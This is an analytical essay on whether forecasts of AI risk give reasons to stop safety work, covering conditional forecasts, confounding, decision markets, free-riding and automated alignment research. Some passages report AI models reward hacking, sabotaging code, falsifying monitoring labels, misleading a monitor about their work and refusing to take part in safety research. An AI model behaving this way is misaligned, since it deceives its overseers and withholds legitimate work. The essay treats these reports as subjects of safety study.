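This is a better argument for giving up than the idle argument, because it is about what effort causes. If success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless, more work achieves little. *Success without dignity* uses the same model to argue for more work, on the grounds that AI could still go many different ways and extra effort is most valuable when the outcome is uncertain. A 10% risk of disaster is hardly a reason to stop, since effort would still have a little over a third of its maximum effect.

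But the model's assumptions are doubtful. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two campaigns for a city council bill. In the first, the council members are undecided and likely to listen to constituents. In the second, the mayor has probably made up their mind and most members will follow, but you don't know which side the mayor is on. You give the bill even odds in both cases, but campaigning could easily change the result in the first and probably won't in the second. The second bill has even odds only because you are averaging over two possibilities, that it is almost certain to pass and that it is almost certain to fail, and campaigning achieves little in either.

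The same thing can happen with a 90% forecast of disaster. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that making AI safe is impossible, and a 20% chance that it is possible, in which case the chance of success is 50%. The overall risk is 90%, so the formula gives an effect of 0.09k. But effort has no effect in the first case and an effect of 0.25k in the second, so the correct average is 20% of 0.25k, or 0.05k. If k is constant, uncertainty about where we are on the curve always makes effort less effective than the formula suggests.

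There is also no general reason to expect a logistic curve. Cotton-Barratt's essay, which the Global Priorities Project also published, proposes a log-uniform distribution of difficulty, meaning that the threshold is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 units of effort as between 10 and 100. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses this distribution to estimate the value of adding to the work that others will do anyway. If the threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000 units, 10 units give a 33% chance of success, about 32 give even odds, and 100 give 67%. One more unit adds 1.4 percentage points at 10 units, about 0.5 at 32, and only 0.1 at 100. Extra effort is therefore most valuable near the beginning, when success is still unlikely, rather than at even odds.

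Both curves also treat safety as all or nothing. Some safety work makes a disaster smaller without preventing it, and that work can be valuable even if the chance of a disaster doesn't change.

### A forecast with and without safeguards

A more direct approach is to ask forecasters for the risk under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

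According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 27 of the panel's 46 experts had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate, most often in biology or medicine. The panel considered thirteen possible AI abilities. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Another was enabling half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

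| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's refusals. The other was a legal requirement for companies that make DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and orders. Together, the two safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points that the influenza ability had added.

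If the experts were right, reducing the annual risk by 0.85 points would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average, because each of these epidemics would kill more than 100,000 people. That benefit is easy to miss because even the 1.25% looks small, and someone who saw only the 0.3% could easily have concluded that there was nothing to do.

The 0.3% averages over futures with and without the AI abilities, as in the formula above. If a single forecaster gave both 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the virology result, the ceiling formula implies that they gave that result at most a 20% chance of arriving in time. Most of the panel did expect it only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

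*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that a newer panel's median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, not close to the 1.5% that the conditional forecast would suggest. The newer panel had 77 people. The panels and questions differed somewhat, so the comparison is loose, but it gives a reason not to assume that a conditional forecast will match what forecasters believe once the condition is met.

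### Why a condition is not a cause

A conditional forecast is about futures in which the safeguards exist, and those futures may also differ from the rest in other ways. The difference between 1.25 and 0.4 may therefore not be due to the safeguards alone.

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecaster, gives an extreme example. FutureSearch asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single event, depending on whether the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 to pause the training of the most advanced models. The answers were 62% with the law and 8% without it. If the law caused this difference, it would make such a disaster almost eight times as likely. But the model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its written reasoning was that Congress would act so quickly only after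 a great shock. That shock would probably also account for the damage.

Statisticians call it confounding when something else affects both the action and the outcome. They write P(O | A) for the probability of O in cases where A happens, and P(O | do(A)) for the probability of O if someone steps in and makes A happen. To decide whether to do A, you usually want the second.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example where the probability of an outcome given a choice doesn't reflect the choice's effect on that outcome, even though everyone agrees on the facts. Americans are about to elect either Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush and want to know who is less likely to bring on a North Korean nuclear attack. In each of seven equally likely states of the world, whether the attack happens doesn't depend on who wins.

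| | Clinton is going to win | Bush is going to win |
|---|---|---|
| **North Korea's leader stays in power** | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| **Rebels overthrow the leader** | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| **Chance of attack** | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Voters who compared the chance of an attack given a Clinton win (1/3) with the chance given a Bush win (1/4) would choose Bush for safety. But their choice makes no difference, because the chance of an attack would be 2/7 whichever candidate they intervened to make win. Clinton's number is higher only because the leader survives in a larger share of the states in which she wins.

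Forecasters do reason this way when researchers ask them about policies. In *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute says that participants in the institute's studies have treated a policy's adoption as evidence about what else must have happened by then. Asking them to hold everything else equal doesn't fully solve the problem, according to the essay, because a world in which only the policy changes will never occur, so nobody can score the forecast.

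Confounding could have moved the biology forecast in either direction. A law on DNA orders might suggest that governments are competent and careful, which would make the safeguards look better than they are, or that somebody had nearly caused an epidemic, which would make them look worse. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes being correct about actions that people might take from being correct about actions they never will. If no government ever requires the checks, nobody will find out whether 0.4% was right.

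Forecasters can build an estimate from its parts instead of asking about whole futures. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this using past cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. It concludes that if AI made ten more in every hundred science and engineering undergraduates able to make viruses as complex as influenza, and a further study of how attackers operate also gave worrying results, the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. That comes to about 10,000 deaths a year on average. A model like this makes the causal steps explicit, but an error in any of them carries through to the result.

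### Getting an effect out of a forecast

Much of the work on this problem concerns decision markets, in which people bet on the results of different actions. The organiser compares the prices, chooses an action and refunds the bets on the actions not chosen. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government based on these markets, which he calls "futarchy".

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a market's prices aren't necessarily causal estimates, even when the market makes the decision. For example, an organiser might let people bet on two coins, flip only the one with the higher price, pay its buyers a dollar if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders should pay more for coin B, even though coin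 A is slightly better, because if someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser won't flip it, and its buyers will get their money back. Dynomight also proves that no payout rule will make traders always bid what they believe if the market refunds bets when the price is low.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the arithmetic but thinks the problem is avoidable. The bias appears when the decision depends on information that comes out after traders set a price. Hanson would let people with inside knowledge trade, and would announce the time of the decision just before it happens. If nobody knows when the decision will be made, the organiser can hold a market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options. An actual market on the two coins supports this. Traders at first bid coin B well above coin A, but a day before closing the organiser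 revealed what coin B was, and the final prices were right.

A shock could come after the forecast about the AI pause and before the law, which is the order Hanson warns against. Asking again on the day of the vote would help, because everyone would know by then whether a shock had happened. But it would not help anyone deciding today whether to campaign for the law.

Another remedy is to measure the confounder. In the election example, you would estimate the chance of an attack separately for futures where the leader survives and futures where he doesn't, then weight each estimate by how likely those futures are. This gives the correct 2/7 for both candidates. But each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of estimates, so ten would require 1,024 for each candidate, and people would still argue about whether those were the right ten.

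Choosing at random is more reliable. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a fixed rule, such as always taking the action with the best forecast, doesn't always reward honest forecasts. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a design for predicting which scientific findings will hold up when the studies are repeated. The organisers might give every study a 5% chance of being repeated, and pay 20 times as much on the selected studies to make up for the bets that never pay. Because the selection is random, nothing can affect both it and the result. The drawback is that the organisers have to accept whatever is selected. That is reasonable for choosing which studies to repeat, but few governments would decide on an AI pause by lottery.

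FutureSearch's solution is to ask its AI forecaster only about decisions that one person will make soon and can't easily reverse, and to supply the relevant facts. The forecaster then answers as if it were in the room advising that person. The company considers this a good fit for grants, where one funder decides and doesn't get the money back. Its evidence is that the forecaster's reasoning looks like a good adviser's, which is weaker evidence than a test against what the grants achieved. The company says it hasn't solved its own example of the pause.

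### What a forecast adds to effort

A forecast can also make effort more valuable by showing people where to direct it. Suppose one of two equally likely threats will arise, and a team has time to prepare for only one of them. The chance of serious harm is 10% if the team prepared for the threat that arises and 20% if it didn't.

| | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| **No forecast, no preparation** | 20% |
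| **Perfect forecast, no preparation** | 20% |
| **No forecast, preparation for one threat** | 15% |
| **Perfect forecast, preparation for the right threat** | 10% |

Without a forecast, the team has to guess which threat to prepare for. It guesses right half the time, which leaves an average risk of 15%. With a perfect forecast, it always prepares for the right threat, and the risk is 10%. The same preparation now removes ten percentage points of risk instead of five, so the forecast has doubled what the effort achieves. But if the team reads the forecast and does nothing, the risk stays at 20%.

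Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. It is the expected result of the best decision you could make with the information, minus that of the best decision without it. An imperfect forecast can still have value. If it names the right threat 80% of the time, following it reduces the risk to 12%, so it is worth three percentage points.

Information has no value in this sense if it couldn't change the decision. Suppose the team already knows that one threat is 90% likely. Preparing for that threat leaves a risk of 11%, while following the forecast that is right 80% of the time would leave 12%. The team should therefore ignore the forecast, even though it was useful before.

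In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a related measure to look for better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question, which was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, still gave only about 6% of the maximum possible information, compared with less than 0.3% for the best popular question.

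McCaslin and colleagues measured how much an answer would change people's beliefs, not how much it would improve their decisions. An event could double someone's estimate of the risk without changing their plans. The ninefold difference is also uncertain because it comes from only eight forecasters making quick estimates about remote events.

The estimated risk can fall without anyone having made the world safer. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about climate change. Cutting emissions lowered the risk of extreme warming, while better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide lowered only our estimate of that risk.

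The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed changed its estimate in this second way. A nonprofit called Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to learn laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use LLMs. About 5% of the novices with LLMs finished the three main tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. When 65 of the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the trial hadn't prevented any outbreaks.

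The forecasters also said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the novices with LLMs succeeded, and still only 5% of the others. A government that would require checks on DNA orders at 0.7% but not at 0.2% has a good reason to pay for that trial. If a government would require the checks in either case, the result can't improve that decision, and waiting for it would only delay the checks.

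## When safety work would add nothing

Facts about what causes an outcome could show that safety work is worthless, but a forecast alone can't. Safety work would add nothing if AI would be safe without it, if other people would do all of it anyway, if AI systems would do it later and better, or if it had no chance of succeeding.

### If AI is safe by default

The optimistic case is partly technical. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they pick up detailed knowledge of what people want and consider wrong before anyone trains them to behave well. Developers then only have to bring out that knowledge, which should be easier than writing down human values from scratch.

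There is also a commercial argument that safety work would add nothing. Nobody wants to pay for an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files, so companies will fix these faults to make money, without urging from people who worry about catastrophes.

Tests published by the startup Gray Swan in December 2026 give this some support. Gray Swan measured "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% of the time, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those companies have customers to lose too, so commercial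 pressure evidently isn't enough. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the results will start a "race to the top" on safety. Such a race would strengthen the commercial pressure, but it would depend on someone doing the testing.

The low figures also don't show how models would behave without safety work. Anthropic, for one, puts its models through extensive alignment training before release, so its 4.1% reflects that training.

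Commercial pressure is weakest for the worst harms. Customers punish faults that they notice and suffer from, but an epidemic caused with an AI's help would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, and users won't notice a model that misbehaves only when nobody is checking. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI.

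A forecast of low risk makes safety work redundant only if the risk would be low even with nobody trying to reduce it, including AI companies' own safety teams. If the risk is low because of those teams, their work is valuable, and at most the work of outsiders is redundant.

### How much weight low estimates can bear

Optimists can also point to forecasters who put the risk very low. The best-known low estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the Forecasting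 Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned experts gave 20%.

These forecasts are unconditional, but an estimate of 0.12% from people with a good record would still be a reason to think little risk is left to remove. The strength of that reason depends on how accurate their forecasts about AI have been.

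In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about AI's results on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
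|---|---|---|
| **Score reached on MATH** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **Score reached on MMLU** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score reached on QuALITY** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The four misses probably share one cause, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures: language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. The forecasters also expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

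Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risk. So neither the superforecasters' general record nor their mistakes about mathematics is evidence for or against the 0.4% estimate.

The mistakes are still a reason to raise the low estimates somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, the median expert considered an AI catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. If a superforecaster had reached 0.4% by assuming slow progress, and the same ratio applied to extinction, the corrected figure would be 2%. That is far below the concerned experts' estimate of 20%, but it is a large risk of everybody dying.

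More recent forecasts have the same fault. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize class in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

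Professional test designers have made the same mistake. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra correctly predicted that more computing power would drive progress, but she centred her forecast for AGI on the 2050s, about twenty years too late according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

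Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This gives some support to sceptics about risk, because harm depends on what AI does, not on its test scores. But a slow effect on employment doesn't show that an epidemic or a loss of control would also be slow.

The scenario AI 2027 is at the other extreme. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, compared its predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the best score on a standard programming test reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion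 instead of $18 billion. An outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker*, listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track by April 2026 and four as behind. The rest were still emerging or not yet testable.

One of the scenario's most important numbers now looks about right. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that in the scenario, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's November estimate for AI research at Anthropic was about the same.

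A forecast that many people dismissed as wild has been closer to the truth about capabilities than the cautious ones. However, the predictions that anyone has been able to grade are about products, revenue and research speed. They don't test whether AI systems will turn against people, which is the part of the scenario that risk sceptics reject.

### If other people will do the work

Someone can accept that safety work matters and still leave it to others. A reassuring forecast seems to support this choice, since its optimism may come from the forecaster's expectation that others will do the work.

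Suppose ten companies could each do a year of safety work for $1 million. If none does, the chance of an AI disaster is 12%, and each company that does the work lowers that chance by one percentage point. A disaster would cost each company $50 million. A forecaster expects all ten to do the work and publishes a risk of 2%.

One company decides that the forecast of 2% is low enough and considers not paying for the safety work. The table shows its expected cost, which is its spending on the work plus its average loss from a disaster.

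| | The other nine do the work | The other nine stop |
|---|---|---|
| **This company does the work** | $2 million | $6.5 million |
| **This company stops** | $1.5 million | $6 million |

Whatever the others do, the company saves half a million dollars by stopping. Dominance reasoning is reliable here, unlike in the air-raid shelter, provided that one company's decision doesn't affect the other nine. But if all ten companies reason this way, the risk rises to 12%, and each expects to lose $6 million instead of $2 million. The 2% forecast was correct if all ten companies did the work, but they stopped because of it.

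Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each company benefits from work it would rather others paid for. This explains why companies might do too little safety work, but the work is still valuable. Each company's $1 million reduces the ten companies' combined losses by $5 million on average, and a real disaster would also hurt many people outside the industry. The work is a bad investment only for a company that ignores everyone else's losses, so someone who wants to reduce the total risk has no reason to free-ride.

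That person could instead leave because somebody else would take their place. Suppose a charity pays for exactly ten safety teams and has a queue of equally good applicants. If one team leaves, the next in the queue replaces it and the risk stays at 2%. The departing team was redundant because another team would start if it stopped, not because nine other teams were working. If the replacement were only half as good, leaving would add half a percentage point to the risk. And if there were only three teams in the queue, nobody would replace the fourth team to leave.

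There could also be more teams than the problem needs. Suppose any eight of the ten would be enough to solve it. Two teams are then surplus, but nobody can tell from this which two should leave. If each team independently leaves with a probability of 20%, eight will remain on average, but there is a 32% chance that fewer than eight will. So even when some of the work is redundant, people have to agree on who stops.

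Someone who expects others to do safety work has a good reason to stop their own only if they know the others would do more to make up for it. A low forecast of risk doesn't contain that information.

### If AI will do the work later

AI systems might also take over the work. They already do some safety research, so it could make sense to wait until they can do all of it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to an AI monitor. After the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small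 open model for about half an hour, received a score and shared it with the other agents. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and were not told that one further benchmark existed.

For each fault, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on the hidden benchmark. The methods that the researchers tried on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours devising a method. An agent costs about $4 an hour. The agents found a better method for all seven faults that the human ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

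The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. But an employer choosing between the two would care that the agents can make 150 attempts cheaply.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a test covering all ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. People who devise training methods for well-measured faults in small models have good reason to think that AI will soon do this work better than they can.

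However, the agents depended on people who had already decided which faults mattered, built ways to measure them and checked that the measurements were sound. An agent has nothing to improve if nobody has noticed the fault yet. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could do more damage.

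Much safety research has no score to improve, so someone has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make that judgment. They had a model write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and rate them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one. Other researchers' ratings favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most models did little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

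With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the order of the models means little. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the benchmark measures only agreement with researchers, who could be wrong. Still, the models did strikingly badly at this, given how well they do on other tasks.

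A larger test also found weaknesses in models' research judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same topics as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper, so these don't seem to be good ideas that people had missed.

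The AI also has to be willing to do the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, but two of the models, both now old, often refused to take part in the research.

Even if AI will eventually be better at every kind of safety research, it doesn't follow that everyone should wait. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed this choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Work done close to a threat has the advantage that people can see more clearly what the threat is, whereas someone preparing decades ahead may solve the wrong problem. But some work is worth more if it comes early:

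- It is easier to set the direction of a field while the field is small.
- Time spent improving one's own skills pays off in all the work that follows.
- Someone who recruits others early adds their work as well.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the last.

Ord gives the best general reason for putting off direct research on particular risks. But in 2014 Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, learning and growth, and then turn more to direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's schedule, people should now be doing more direct research.

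Automated researchers strengthen the case for waiting, because they make later work faster, but also the case against it, because some work must still be done in sequence. Suppose they work ten times as fast as people and become available three months before the first dangerous system. They could then do 30 months' worth of human research before that system arrives. But if one necessary experiment involves watching a model work for six months, they couldn't finish it in time, however many of them there were. Chen and colleagues expect a similar limit for faults that appear only after an agent has been working for days, and they warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

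Waiting for automated researchers to do the safety work would be the right choice if they were trustworthy, could do all of it and would arrive early enough to finish it. But someone has to find out whether they are trustworthy before relying on them, and that safety work can't wait until they arrive. The benchmarks and monitors they need also have to exist by the time they start.

### If it is too late or too hard

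Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the view that efforts to make advanced AI safe will almost certainly fail. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people usually solve hard technical problems by failing and trying again, but that the first failure to control an AI far more intelligent than people would kill everyone. Safety methods can be tested on weaker systems, but they may stop working on systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

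Yudkowsky does not conclude that people should give up. *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, published on April Fools' Day 2022, proposes judging work by how much it raises the log odds of survival. On that scale, doubling the odds counts equally however low they start. He also tells readers not to comfort themselves with a convenient but unlikely assumption, because they would then be working on a problem that doesn't exist.

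A small increase in a tiny chance of survival can be very valuable. If humanity has a one in a thousand chance of surviving, doubling it to two in a thousand would save about eight million of eight billion lives on average. This doesn't show that any particular project would double the chance, and a pessimist may reasonably say that most projects wouldn't change it at all.

Yudkowsky has since put more effort into politics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, because they think technical research will not be ready in time. Pursuing such a treaty is also safety work, so even this very pessimistic view rules out only some kinds.

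Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more radical argument in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, that safe AGI is impossible in principle. They claim that no intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out what it will conclude. If people had a fairly simple procedure for predicting whether a very intelligent AI would do harm, the AI could run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. Since that is impossible, they conclude, no such procedure can exist.

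The argument is weak because it depends on certainty. Reducing the chance of harm from 20% to 5% is valuable even though it doesn't guarantee safety. People also build reliable machines without a procedure that can check every possible machine. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about an earlier impossibility proof, noting that no general method can decide whether any given program will behave like a calculator, yet calculators work. They reply that deliberation is different from calculation, but they offer this as an intuition, not a proof. If AGI can't be made safe, they recommend not resignation but a radical rethinking of AI safety and its relation to politics.

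Hopelessness would make all safety work redundant only if no one could make the system safe, stop or delay it (including by deciding not to build it), or reduce the harm from the resulting disaster. Arguments that alignment is hard support only the claim that the system can't be made safe.

Other people think there may be a solution but no time left to find it. In November 2026, the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. Anyone who believes that should drop some projects, but not necessarily all.

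Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. The quick one takes six months and would reduce the risk of disaster by one percentage point. The slow one takes four years and would reduce it by two points, but only if dangerous AI hasn't arrived by then. Assume that dangerous AI won't arrive in the first six months.

| Chance that dangerous AI arrives within four years | Average value of the quick project | Average value of the slow project |
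|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 1 point | 1.6 points |
| **70%** | 1 point | 0.6 points |

The forecast changes which project is better, and the slow one loses most of its value, but doing nothing is not the best choice in either case. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year has less reason to start a doctoral programme and more reason to protect existing models from theft, monitor AI agents that do research, or press for a pause.

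Forecasts of timing also change too quickly to justify planning for a single date. The AI Futures Project's timelines grew longer during 2025. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a few months. By November, Kokotajlo's baseline forecast put an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks many people changed their estimates too much that month, and advises preparing both for upheaval in 2027 and for a fairly normal 2029. The forecasters haven't treated a short timeline as a reason to stop safety work. The AI Futures Project published its next update late, partly because its staff were busy finishing *AI 2040*, their plan for delaying superintelligence.

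## Predictions that change what they predict

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive and a plan for delaying it. If the forecasts alarmed governments and led them to adopt the plan, the forecasts would turn out wrong partly because the group had published them.

### Merton's two prophecies

The American sociologist Robert Merton discussed predictions that change what they predict in a 1936 article on the unintended results of deliberate action. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised, and their unions slowed the trend Marx had described. Marx's prediction was self-defeating, meaning that publishing it made the predicted outcome less likely.

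A self-fulfilling prediction is one whose publication makes the predicted event more likely. The term comes from Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, so they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof of having been right, which Merton called a "reign of error".

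Now suppose the bank had already lost most of its money and regulators were going to close it on Friday. A rumour starts a run that closes the bank on Wednesday instead, but the bank would have failed that week anyway. Its failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. The rumour comes true in both cases, so its accuracy can't show whether it made any difference. That depends on how likely the bank was to fail without the rumour.

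Merton investigated this in a real case. Many American unions excluded Black workers on the grounds that they would break strikes. Shut out of union jobs, many of those workers had little choice but to replace strikers. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, and not the reverse, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared in industries where unions had admitted them. This method compares places where people acted on a prediction with places where they didn't.

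### How a published forecast can stay correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions like these make economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority to matter would change what people do and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two papers from 1954 that replied to this argument. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three argued that a forecaster can, in principle, publish a number that already allows for people's reaction to it.

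Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) its true probability once people have read the forecast and reacted. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

A correct forecast must exist if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the difference f(p) − p is zero or higher when p is 0, and zero or lower when p is 1. Because f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. The 1954 papers used a more general theorem, due to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of many quantities at once.

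Suppose that p is the published risk of a disaster, and that people work harder to prevent it the higher p is, so that

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

| Published risk | True risk after people react | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 80% | 80 points too low |
| **20%** | 68% | 48 points too low |
| **50%** | 50% | None |
| **80%** | 32% | 48 points too high |
| **100%** | 20% | 80 points too high |

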